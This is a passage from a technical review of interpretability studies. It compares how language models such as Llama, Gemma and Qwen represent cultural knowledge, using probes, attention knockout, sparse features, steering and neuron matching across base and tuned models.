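This is the most uniform result in the study, but it may have little to do with culture. The lens applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, but that step is trained to read only the last layer, so it can miss information that earlier layers hold in another form. The paper acknowledges this and uses the lens only to compare the order of events. Running the lens on questions about capital cities or chemical symbols would help show whether the result is specific to culture. If those answers also appeared only in the last 12% of layers,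 the result would reflect a general property of these transformers or of the lens.

The late peak in the paper's patching experiment, described earlier, is also hard to interpret. The experiment copied activations at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. At the final layer, this replaces everything the answer is computed from, so the model has to prefer the same answer it would have preferred under the other prompt. The method therefore makes a late peak almost inevitable, and in six models the peak was at the last layer. The point where the effect starts is more informative. The effect stayed near its baseline through the first third of the network and rose through the middle. Each model had only 20 comparisons, tested at every fourth layer, and the figure for Qwen-3.6-27B is an estimate based on the logit lens.

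The depth at which the probe did best varied more. It was early in the Gemma models, around the middle in Yi, and late in Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Phi-4. This looks like a counterexample to the idea that models agree on depth, but it could be mostly noise. In almost every model, probe accuracy rose early and then stayed roughly flat. With 270 figures and an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is

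$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{270}} \approx 0.024$$

When a probe's accuracy is nearly flat across layers, differences of a point or two decide which layer scores highest. The depth at which the probe first reaches, say, 95% of its best accuracy would be a more stable measure.

### From topic to country to answer

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, a second language model that describes another model's activations in words. They fitted separate adapters (small sets of extra weights) for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B, then asked the decoder, for each layer, what that layer's activations were about.

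One question was about snacks at South Korean shopping malls. The decoder's output for Llama's layer 8 described the appeal of a certain snack, and its output for layers 10–14 described snacks in Japan. Korean snacks appeared at layer 18, and hotteok, the filled pancake that Llama later named, appeared at layer 22. Averaged over many questions, the topic appeared first in all three models, then the country, then the answer. A neighboring country or a wider region often appeared before the right country.

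The activations came from the instruction after the question, so the decoder couldn't read the country's name directly from the tokens that spell it. The target culture therefore appears only after information about it has reached the later tokens. The table shows the average layer at which it first appeared for BLEnD questions, converted to relative depth.

| Country | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
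|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| United States | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Spain | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| South Korea | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Ethiopia | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Algeria | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average of ten countries | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The three models reach the countries in much the same order. The rank correlation between each pair of models over the ten countries is 0.90 to 0.98, and 0.76 to 0.94 on a second set of questions. Depth varies more between countries within a model than between the models' averages. Llama reaches China about 28% of its depth earlier than Algeria, while the three models' averages span only 11%. Reporting a single "culture layer" for each model would hide most of this variation.

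However, the decoder is also a language model, and it might produce "China" more readily than "Algeria" whatever activations it receives. If all three decoders had this bias, they would produce the same order even if the models they describe did not. Yu and colleagues found that the decoder's descriptions matched a model's later reasoning better when they came from cultural questions than from science questions or random noise. This supports the method in general but not the order of the countries. To test the order, they could give the decoder activations from sentences that only name a country. If Algeria still appeared later than China, the decoder would be causing at least part of the delay.

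### Similar maps of the world, different defaults

The coarsest comparison uses a whole layer's activations rather than individual units. Arif and colleagues built CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, and ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. They averaged each model's activations over each country's scenarios, using a layer halfway through Llama and slightly past halfway in the other two models. They then measured the distance between every pair of country averages.

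The models' maps are similar. Across all 2,775 country pairs, Llama's distances have a rank correlation of 0.86 with Qwen's, and Gemma's have a correlation of 0.70 with each of the others. Countries also tend to be closer on the maps if their people give similar answers in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. After accounting for geography, this correlation is only moderate (0.23–0.44).

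This is good evidence that models can share a structure without sharing units, because the distances don't depend on which neurons or features carry the information. But some of the agreement may come from the scenarios, which differ by country and were the same for all three models. If the scenarios for two countries both mention removing shoes or deferring to elders, any competent model would place those countries near each other. Distances calculated from the scenarios' words alone would show how much of the agreement this explains.

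The studies differ on which country or culture models default to. Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country in all three models, and concluded that the models default to it when no country is given. When Yu and colleagues' decoder reported the wrong culture, the most common one was Japan for Llama-3.1-8B, while it was usually the United States for Gemma-3-4B and the Inuit for Ministral-8B.

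Both teams studied the same Llama model, so at least one of these defaults depends on the method. The "Inuit" result makes the decoder a likely source of error, since it is hard to see why a question about Spain would activate a representation of the Inuit in Ministral. But the tests also differ, since one compares prompts with and without a country and the other collects errors on questions about a particular country.

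### How a false norm reaches the answer

The false norms discussed earlier, meaning false statements about customs, also come from CultureLens. One prompt tells the model that people in Thailand generally give direct criticism, then asks how a colleague should respond to a flawed project plan. The model resists the false norm if its advice still fits the documented one.

Arif and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the answer from attending to the false norm, either in all layers or only in the middle band (layers 12–15 in Llama and 18–23 in Gemma). The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted that norm.

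| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Blocked in all layers | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| Blocked in the middle band | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| Blocked in eight chosen heads in the band | 46.5 | 23.5 |
| Blocked in eight random heads in the band | 20.5 | 13.0 |
| No norm stated | 58.8 | 68.0 |

In relative depth, both bands cover the same eighth of the network. Two bands of this width placed at random would start within one Llama layer of each other about 7% of the time. The match is suggestive, but it comes from only two models. Blocking a later band of the same width barely changed resistance in either model.

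Llama and Gemma take in the norm at about the same depth, but Llama does so through far fewer attention heads. In Llama, blocking eight of the band's 128 heads had almost exactly the same effect as blocking them all. In Gemma, blocking eight of the band's 96 heads had only about a fifth of the full effect.

The researchers chose the heads using the margin, which is the log-probability of a fixed correct answer minus that of a fixed wrong one. The same selection rule chose eight heads in each model, and by the margin these accounted for 80% of the band's effect in Llama and 57% in Gemma. When the models wrote full answers, the shares were 98% in Llama and 21% in Gemma. A study that used only the margin could have reported that a small group of heads accounts for most of the effect in both models.

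The researchers used a different method for Qwen-3.5-27B because most of its layers pass information between tokens without attention weights that can be blocked. They erased the norm after a given layer by replacing the activations at the norm's tokens with an average from the rest of the scenario. Erasing the norm has no effect once the model has copied the relevant information from it to other tokens.

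In Llama and Gemma, erasing the norm just before the middle band changed the margin about 90% as much as erasing it after the first layer. By the end of the band, this figure had fallen to 27% in Llama and 41% in Gemma. In Qwen it fell more slowly, from 86% at layer 24 (relative depth 0.38) to 64% at layer 32 (0.50) and 10% at layer 56 (0.88).

Qwen is therefore a partial counterexample to the claim that models take in a norm at the same depth. It looks less unusual when judged by its written answers. Erasing the norm after layer 24 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, but erasing it after layer 36 (relative depth 0.56) raised it only to 54.5%. About three-quarters of the effect on the answers had passed to other tokens by that layer, compared with roughly 80–85% by the middle of the network in the other two models.

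### A similar stage with a different role

Arif and colleagues also looked for signs that a model compares the norm with the country. If $h$ is the activation at the end of the prompt, the combined effect of a country $C$ and a norm $n$, beyond what each contributes separately, is

$$I^n = h_{C+n} - h_C - h_n + h_{\varnothing}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the prompt with neither. If the model only added the two effects together, $I^n$ would be zero.

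In early layers, $I^n$ was nearly the same for a true norm (one that fits the country) and a false one, with cosine similarities of 0.96–0.99. The similarity then dropped to about 0.7, at relative depths of 0.31–0.44 in Llama, 0.46–0.58 in Gemma and 0.44–0.56 in Qwen. All three models therefore process true and false norms differently from roughly the middle of the network.

But this difference predicts resistance much better in Qwen than in Llama or Gemma. The researchers turned it into a score and measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen resisting case scores higher than a non-resisting one. A score with no predictive value would get 0.5. The AUROC was 0.731 in Qwen and 0.575 in the other two models. Qwen also resisted most often, in 42.9% of its answers on the full benchmark, compared with 17.6% for Llama and 16.2% for Gemma.

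So a stage can appear at a similar depth in different models but do a different job. Researchers would have called the models consistent if they had compared only where the difference appears.

### Sparse features for countries

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for cultural sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 4,334 statements about 22 countries and scored each feature by the mutual information between its activation $A_j$ and the country label $C$:

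$$I(A_j;C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c)\,\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

This measures how much you learn about the country from the feature's activation. Suppose there are equally many statements about Greece, Italy and Japan. A feature that is active on every statement about Greece and no others has a score of $\ln 3 - \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.64$. A feature that is active on every statement about Greece or Italy but none about Japan has the same score, because its inactivity identifies Japan. Features that countries share can therefore rank highly. One feature in Gemma-2-9B responds to olives and olive oil and is especially active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

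To steer a model toward a country, the researchers took the average activations of the selected features for that country and subtracted the average for the other countries. If $\delta$ is this difference and $D$ is the sparse autoencoder's decoder, they changed each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha D\delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then compared stories, recipes and other short texts from the steered model with texts from an unsteered model that had been told the user's country.

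Steering produced the strongest gains in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, two AI judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. Its cultural details were rarer in 53% of comparisons and less rare in 17%. Steering helped Gemma-2-2B less, with rarer details in 37% of comparisons and less rare ones in 29%. For Egypt and Israel, steering without naming the country did worse than prompting, even in Gemma-2-9B.

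These win rates probably overstate how well steering works. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered text scored higher on culture than the prompted model's text, and they don't mention using separate prompts for this choice. They also didn't compare their method with a simpler one by Veselovsky and colleagues, which uses the difference between a model's activations with and without a country's name in the prompt. If the simpler method worked as well, the success of steering would be weak evidence about sparse features in particular.

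Steering two model families successfully doesn't show that they have the same features. Each model has its own dictionary, and the researchers described individual features only for Gemma-2-9B. It is unknown whether Llama has an olive oil feature that responds to the same four countries.

Even within one model, the features selected depend on the statements used to find them. When all the statements named their country, 14% of the features selected in Gemma-2-2B were in the first layer. After the researchers added statements without country names, that share fell to 0.2%. Of the 4,473 features selected with the first set of statements, only 888 were also selected with the full set, though the highest-ranked features were largely the same. A comparison between models would need to account for this variation.

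### Features that predict an answer without controlling it

Arif and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders to test whether a few features represent a model's decision to resist a false norm. From layer 34 of 64 onward, Qwen's best single feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.83–0.87, nearly as good as the 0.91–0.92 from the full set of activations. The best single features in Llama and Gemma reached only 0.62 and 0.66.

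This difference could reflect how the models organize the decision, but it could also come from the autoencoders for Llama and Gemma, which were poor for this purpose. At almost every layer, their reconstruction error was larger than the variation between scenarios. Even all their active features together predicted resistance less well than the original activations did (0.72 versus 0.78 in Llama, 0.79 versus 0.83 in Gemma). Either model could therefore have a good feature that its autoencoder didn't capture.

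The Qwen feature was active in 89% of answers that resisted a false norm and 37% of those that didn't. With true norms, it was active in 65% of answers that went against the norm and 17% of those that followed it. It therefore seems to track whether Qwen is about to depart from what the prompt states, rather than whether the statement is false.

However, the feature barely controls the answer. On 200 scenarios, Qwen resisted 46.2% of the time, and switching the feature off left that rate unchanged. Switching it on raised the rate to 49.5%, and tripling the feature's strength raised it no further. These interventions did affect the model's output, changing the wording of at least 83% of answers. The feature reflects a decision that many other parts of the activation also encode. The researchers ran this test only on Qwen, so it can't show whether features control answers better in the other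 models.

### Does agreement depend on the size of the unit?

The table puts the main comparisons in order, from coarse to fine.

| Comparison | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between 75 countries | Arif and colleagues | Correlations of 0.70–0.86 between models |
| Order in which ten countries appear | Yu and colleagues | Correlations of 0.90–0.98 on BLEnD |
| Depth at which a norm reaches the answer | Arif and colleagues | Same in Llama and Gemma, more gradual in Qwen |
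| Share of the band's effect from eight heads | Arif and colleagues | 98% in Llama, 21% in Gemma |
| Best single feature for predicting resistance | Arif and colleagues | 0.62 in Llama, 0.66 in Gemma, 0.83–0.87 in Qwen |

The same stages appear at roughly the same depth across model families, but the number of units involved varies. The evidence about number comes from only two comparisons, and the second is weaker because the autoencoders differed in quality. These studies show that Llama concentrates a function that Gemma spreads across more units, but they leave open whether the units themselves correspond, because they don't try to match individual heads or features between models.

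Coarse measures also have a statistical advantage. A country's position on the map is an average over about 120 scenarios, which removes much of the noise, but the ranking of a single head or feature can change with the sample. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation between two measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

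Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between models A and B, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the reliabilities of each model's results, meaning how closely they match when researchers repeat the analysis on different questions. Suppose two models' country maps correlate at 0.70 and each map has a reliability of 0.95. The corrected correlation is then 0.74. If a measure of matched units correlated at only 0.30 but had a reliability of 0.40 in each model, its corrected correlation would be 0.75. The coarse and fine measures would then show nearly the same underlying agreement, despite their very different raw correlations.

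None of the coarse results includes a test on a non-cultural subject, either. Yu and colleagues note that moving from broad associations to a specific answer fits earlier findings about how language models recall facts in general. If false statements about chemistry also reach the answer at a relative depth of about 0.4, then Llama and Gemma share a way of reading prompts that isn't specific to culture.

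Model size could account for some of the differences between families. Qwen-3.5-27B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-12B and more than three times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Its single predictive feature and greater resistance might come from its size, architecture or training. Running the same tests on Gemma-3-27B and a Qwen model of about 8 billion parameters would help separate the effects of size and family. If the larger Gemma also had one strongly predictive feature and the smaller Qwen did not, size would be the better explanation.

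## What changes when the backbone stays the same and the training differs

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in size, architecture and training data all at once. Comparing an instruction-tuned model with its base version (the same model after pretraining only) removes most of these differences, because the two share their layers, starting weights and pretraining data. If their cultural units differ by more than measurement noise, the later training must be responsible. Such comparisons suggest that a few attention heads keep a cultural role through instruction tuning, but no one seems to have tracked culture neurons this way.

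The same unit is also easy to find in both an ancestor model and its descendant. In models trained separately, the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. An MLP block adds up what its neurons contribute, so swapping neuron 12 with neuron 4,000, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Neuron 12 in Llama therefore has no connection to neuron 12 in Gemma. Post-training (any training after pretraining) preserves the architecture and the size of every weight matrix, as *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Neuron 12 in layer 7 of a tuned model thus started out as neuron 12 in layer 7 of its ancestor, so you can look it up by its index and test whether it still does the same thing. It may not, since training can change its weights and the input it gets from earlier layers.

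### Attention heads that link an item to an identity

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) looked for attention heads that help a model connect a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, with its associated identity, a process they call cultural binding. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These eight models come from only three main developers, because Mistral AI made both Mistral-7B and, with NVIDIA, Mistral-Nemo-12B.

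The prompts come from N4, a benchmark about cultural appropriation. In one question, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui, and the two candidates, one Chinese and one Caucasian American, are equally experienced. The model can pick one of them or answer that either could be chosen. N4's correct answer is the Chinese speaker, which is debatable, but the experiment only measures how the model responds to the pairing. N4's identities also include religions, races, genders and sexual orientations, so "culture" is broader here than in BLEnD or CVQA.

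For each item, Floro and Benedetto wrote match prompts, which include the related identity and an unrelated one, and mismatch prompts, which replace the related identity with a second unrelated one. Everything else stays the same. They made 847 such pairs for 66 items and balanced them so that each identity appears equally often in each role. They then scored each prompt by

$$S = \ell_c - \log\big(e^{\ell_a}+e^{\ell_b}\big) = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(a)+P(b)}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}}$$

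where $\ell_a$, $\ell_b$ and $\ell_c$ are the log-probabilities of the three options and (c) means that either person could be chosen. Suppose a model gives (c) a probability of 0.90 in the mismatch prompt and 0.60 in the match prompt. $S$ is then 2.20 and 0.41, so $\Delta S$ is −1.79. The size of the average $\Delta S$ is the binding strength. A constant preference for one of the letters affects both prompts equally and cancels out.

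The item comes before the answer options in the prompt, so a head can carry information from the item to the identities but not the other way round. To find the heads, they therefore measured every head's attention from each identity's tokens to the item's tokens, and the average across the two identities. They then trained a logistic regression on these measurements to tell match from mismatch prompts, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. They did this five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the items, and kept the heads that the regression used in at least three runs. This left two or three heads in each instruction-tuned model.

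To test whether the models rely on these heads, Floro and Benedetto blocked attention from the related identity to the item in the selected heads and left the rest of each head's attention in place. They then did the same to the heads with the same indices in the base models.

| Model | Layers of the heads | Binding, tuned | Change when blocked | Binding, base | Change when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
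| Mistral-7B | 8, 9, 12 | 3.45 | −23.5% | 0.044 | −9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11, 13, 16 | 1.95 | −13.2% | 0.192 | −13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7, 8 | 0.98 | −16.4% | 0.049 | −14.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8, 10 | 0.91 | −12.3% | 0.103 | −17.4% |

All eight reductions are statistically significant. Blocking attention from the unrelated identity instead of the related one raised binding by 5–6% in the tuned models. Floro and Benedetto also blocked attention from the related identity in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers of each tuned model. The typical change was about 1% in either direction, and none of the 400 sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. This is good evidence that tuned models from three developers use a few heads for this binding. But more than three-quarters of the binding remained in every model, so other parts of the network must contribute too. The selected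 heads are at similar relative depths, from 0.20 to 0.38, overlapping the range where Yamamoto and colleagues found many of Gemma-3-12B's culture-general neurons.

Llama differed from the other models when Floro and Benedetto changed the strength of the connection instead of blocking it. If $o_{\text{normal}}$ is a head's usual output and $o_{\text{KO}}$ its output with the connection blocked, the scaled output is

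$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}} - o_{\text{KO}})$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the connection, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 3 triples its contribution. Tripling the contribution raised binding by 7–11% in the tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Nemo and Gemma. In tuned Llama, binding was 2% above normal at $\alpha = 2$ but 2% below normal at $\alpha = 3$. Base Llama also peaked early, at 9% above normal, before falling to 2% above.

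The models' written answers showed a similar difference. With $\alpha = 3$, the other three tuned models gained 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points on cultural questions and lost less than one point on neutral questions, where neither identity should matter. Llama gained 1.3 points on cultural questions and lost 1.7 on neutral ones. Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's heads are more involved in retrieving associations than in deciding whether to use them. But the reversal is only a few percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the heads do a different job in Llama.

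### Did the heads form in pretraining?

Floro and Benedetto conclude that the binding mechanism emerges in pretraining and that instruction tuning amplifies it, but their results support the first claim better than the second.

The best evidence for a pretraining origin comes from a follow-up experiment. Using the same items and identities, the researchers asked each model directly which identity is most associated with an item, then repeated the search for heads. In all four base models, the search found every original head again, plus one extra head in three of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding both of its original heads again by chance is extremely unlikely. Because the search used the base models' own attention patterns, these heads must already have attended differently to related and unrelated identities before instruction tuning.

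It is less clear how much the heads affect a base model's decisions. Blocking them lowers base Mistral-7B's binding score from 0.0438 to 0.0399. At its average score, that changes the probability of answering that either person could be chosen by about 0.1 percentage points. Floro and Benedetto didn't run the random-head test on the base models, because binding there is so weak that the comparison would be less sensitive. Without that test, we can't tell whether blocking other heads in the same layers would have had a similar effect. The base-model measurements could also be quite noisy. In base Llama, blocking the selected heads' attention from the related identity lowered binding by 14.5%, while blocking attention from the unrelated identity raised it by 11.8%, which was not significantly different from zero.

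The base models' weak binding may also have little to do with culture. If a model gave all three options the same probability, $S$ would be $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The base models' average scores are all between −0.85 and −0.52, so they spread their probability fairly evenly across the options. They do the same on the direct questions. From base to tuned model, binding grew by a factor of 9 to 79, and the corresponding score for the direct questions grew by a factor of 9 to 47. Instruction tuning may have made the models more confident in multiple-choice answers of every kind.

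Counting which option each model gives the highest probability avoids this problem. By this measure, instruction tuning amplified binding in only two of the four pairs, whereas the other measure showed amplification in all four. The share of match prompts where the related identity had the highest probability rose from 44% to 61% in Llama and from 48% to 71% in Nemo, barely changed in Mistral-7B (25% to 27%), and fell from 59% to 26% in Gemma.

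The heads' role also seems to have changed during tuning. In the base models, blocking them reduced the score for direct questions by 19–42%, more than it reduced binding. After tuning, the effect on direct questions shrank relative to the effect on binding in every pair, but binding became the more affected of the two only in Gemma. One of Gemma's heads, in layer 16, was on the list for direct questions in the base model but not in the tuned model, where blocking it still affected binding. A head at the same index can therefore keep one part of its role after tuning and lose another.

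Testing the base models only for heads found in the tuned ones would also miss any head that lost its cultural role during tuning. Searching the base models with the original decision prompts, and running a random-head test on them, would show whether tuning removed any heads from the mechanism.

Floro and Benedetto also searched for individual MLP neurons whose output favors the related identity, but only in the tuned models. They then replaced the activations of the best candidates with their averages. This weakened the preference for the related identity in three of the four models, but not in Gemma. Disabling the neurons and heads together had 1.4 to 1.7 times the effect of disabling the heads alone. Checking the same neurons in the base models would be an easy next step.

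### Training the layers where culture neurons are common

Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether it matters which parts of a model later training changes. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on two general language tasks, QNLI and MRPC. In MRPC, the model must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each time, they updated only about 10% of the parameters, either the seven MLP blocks with the most culture-general neurons or parameters from blocks with none.

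Both versions improved on the task they were trained for. Accuracy on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when the updated blocks were rich in culture-general neurons, and hardly changed when they had none. But this difference depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The main experiment used 0.00003. At 0.00001, neither version lost much cultural accuracy. At 0.00005, both did, although the loss came earlier in the version that updated the blocks rich in these neurons.

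This suggests that later training can damage cultural knowledge more easily in some parts of a model than in others. It doesn't show that damage to the culture-general neurons was the cause, because only 3,880 of the 107,520 neurons in the seven blocks (3.6%) are on the culture-general list. The culture-rich blocks are also all MLPs in layers 7–14, while the others are mostly attention blocks very early or late in the model. Training early-to-middle MLPs might harm factual knowledge of any kind, and a test on chemistry or geography questions would have helped to check this. Updating the same seven blocks while keeping the 3,880 neurons fixed would test their role more directly.

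Yamamoto and colleagues don't report searching for culture neurons again after the fine-tuning. The original neurons could have lost their function, or kept it while changes elsewhere disrupted their input. The model may also have started to rely on different neurons.

### Training a model to reject false norms

Arif and colleagues examined layers and directions in their models' activations after fine-tuning, instead of individual heads or neurons. They trained small sets of added weights for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries. They trained one version on questions that named only the country, and a second version also on prompts that stated values and norms, including false norms that it had to correct.

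The table compares these versions with the untuned models. The middle column gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for telling false norms from true ones using the models' activations. The last column gives the share of the effect of blocking attention to a false norm that comes from the middle layers. Qwen has no figures there because this test doesn't work on it.

| Model | Further training | Answers resisting a false norm | Telling false norms from true | Share of effect in middle band |
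|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 17.3% | 0.69 | 52% |
| | Country only | 5.7% | 0.73 | 51% |
| | With false norms | 85.4% | 0.95 | 25% |
| Gemma | None | 16.8% | 0.67 | 49% |
| | Country only | 4.0% | 0.72 | 37% |
| | With false norms | 87.6% | 0.94 | 3% |
| Qwen | None | 40.8% | 0.85 | |
| | Country only | 15.3% | 0.87 | |
| | With false norms | 92.4% | 0.98 | |

Training on country-only questions made the models better at answering such questions but worse at resisting false norms. Adding examples of false norms raised resistance to at least 85%, including for eight countries left out of the training. The models had therefore learned a general way of handling stated norms, not just facts about particular countries. But they applied it too broadly. Llama followed genuine requests that departed from local custom, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on, 75% of the time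 before training and only 26% afterwards. Adding examples of such requests to the training fixed this.

The change in the middle band matters more for consistency. Before this training, the band accounted for about half of the effect in both Llama and Gemma, but afterwards it accounted for only 3% in Gemma. Training on a few thousand scenarios changed where the model processes a norm, even though its backbone stayed the same. So if two models from different developers process a norm in different places, the cause could be a fairly small difference in their later training.

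These shares come from the relative probabilities of two fixed answers, and Arif and colleagues trained only one version of each kind per model, so the exact figures may not be reliable. They also didn't retest the eight heads they had found in each untuned model. In Llama, those heads had carried nearly all of the middle band's effect, and retesting them could show whether training weakened them or whether later layers stopped using their output.

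### How many units keep their role?

Research on knowledge, language and instruction-following gives some idea of what to expect for culture neurons. At the coarse level of layers and tokens, little seems to change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for where Llama-3.1-8B stores factual knowledge by copying activations between true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. The layers and tokens it found were almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions.

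Neurons can stay in the same layers while their effect changes. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) looked for the neurons that best distinguish two contrasting sets of prompts. In one Llama and one Qwen model, these neurons were concentrated in about the last tenth of the layers, both before and after instruction tuning. But switching them off had different effects in the base and tuned versions, so being in the same layers doesn't establish that neurons have the same function.

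At the level of individual neurons, *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports marked changes in which ones respond to particular kinds of instruction. In LLaMA-2-7B, new ones appeared after fine-tuning, mainly in early and late layers. The paper measures overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either list:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

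Jaccard similarity gives lower figures than a simple percentage overlap. If two lists of 200 neurons share 40, the overlap is 20%, but the Jaccard similarity is 40/360, or about 0.11.

Studies of language neurons often don't test whether the same neurons keep their roles after training. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) identified language neurons in two 7B models before and after preference training, which taught the models to reason in other languages more as they do in English. It compared the number of neurons of each type in each layer, but these counts could stay the same even if training replaced every neuron on the list. *SLAM* (2025) reports that the neurons active for English and for other languages overlapped more after training, but this is overlap between languages within a model, not between a model and the one it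 was trained from.

Post-training may also affect heads and neurons differently. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), skills that depend on attention tend to move between components, while the knowledge in MLP blocks mostly changes in place. If this holds for culture, culture neurons should be easier to track by index than cultural heads. The binding heads are a partial exception because they were already present in the base models. However, Gemma's head in layer 16 changed its role.

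### A test for culture neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of CAPE's "pure" culture neurons, but they used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B, while the original study used the base version. This is the closest thing to a comparison of culture neurons between a model and its ancestor, though it was unintended. Instruction tuning may have changed what those neurons do, or the failure may have come from differences in settings. Running the same code with the same settings on both versions, then comparing the neuron lists by index, would show which.

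For vision-language models, the obvious pair to compare is Pangea-7B and the language model it was built on, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Qwen2-7B-Instruct can't process images, so researchers would have to use text questions, such as those in BLEnD, to select neurons in both models. Selecting 1% of neurons for Ethiopia would give about 5,300 in each model, and two random sets of that size would share about 53.

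A fair comparison also needs to account for noise in the selection. Researchers could split the questions in half, select neurons with each half separately, and check how much the two lists from the same model overlap. Suppose the overlap is 60% within each model. If the lists from Pangea and its ancestor, also made with different halves, overlap by 55%, the image training hardly changed which neurons respond to Ethiopia, whereas an overlap of only 15% would mean it changed most of them.

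Researchers should then switch off the ancestor's Ethiopia neurons in Pangea and measure the self-cross gap on CVQA's image questions. A gap close to the one produced by switching off Pangea's own Ethiopia neurons would mean that Pangea inherited neurons its ancestor used for text and now uses them for images too. If switching off the ancestor's neurons had a selective effect in the ancestor but not in Pangea, image training must have changed their role.

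Running the same test on LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and its Mistral backbone could help explain why LLaVA's self-cross gap is so small. If switching off the backbone's culture neurons selectively hurts its answers to text questions, but switching off the same neurons in LLaVA does not, LLaVA probably lost this specialization during image training. If neither model shows a selective effect, LLaVA probably never had the specialization, or the selector works poorly on Mistral models.

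## Can a single unit in one model be matched to a unit in another?

Researchers can match some neurons one to one between separately trained models, even across model families. The matches usually cover only a few percent of a model's neurons, and the known examples respond to things like commas, medical text and JavaScript. None of the studies that found these matches has matched a culture-sensitive neuron, head or sparse feature to a particular unit in a separately trained model. A search for such a match can also turn up an impressive one by chance, because it compares hundreds of thousands of neurons.

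### Matching models that share a tokenizer

Two models with the same tokenizer split a text into the same tokens, so every neuron in either model has one value per token. Gurnee and colleagues used this to compare five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and calculated the correlation between every neuron $i$ in one model and every neuron $j$ in each of the others:

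$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

Here $v$ is a neuron's activation on a token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. For each neuron, they kept its highest correlation with any neuron in the other model.

They then repeated the search on a rotated baseline, replacing each layer of the other model with random mixtures of its neurons. The mixtures carry essentially the same information as the neurons. If a neuron matches them just as well, the individual neurons in the other model have no special claim to be its counterparts. The difference, averaged over the other models $m$, is the excess correlation:

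$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. A neuron whose best match averages 0.80 and whose best mixture averages 0.25 has an excess correlation of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this figure was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had one in all the others, and matching neurons tended to be at similar depths. The researchers chose models with the same architecture and data because they expected these to be the most alike.

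Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three-quarters. The final figure would be 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6, so the share counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers.

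Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially. Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed them very little. This is hard to believe as written, since it would make nearly all MLP neurons dispensable. They may have switched off a smaller control group, but they don't describe one.

### Matching across model families

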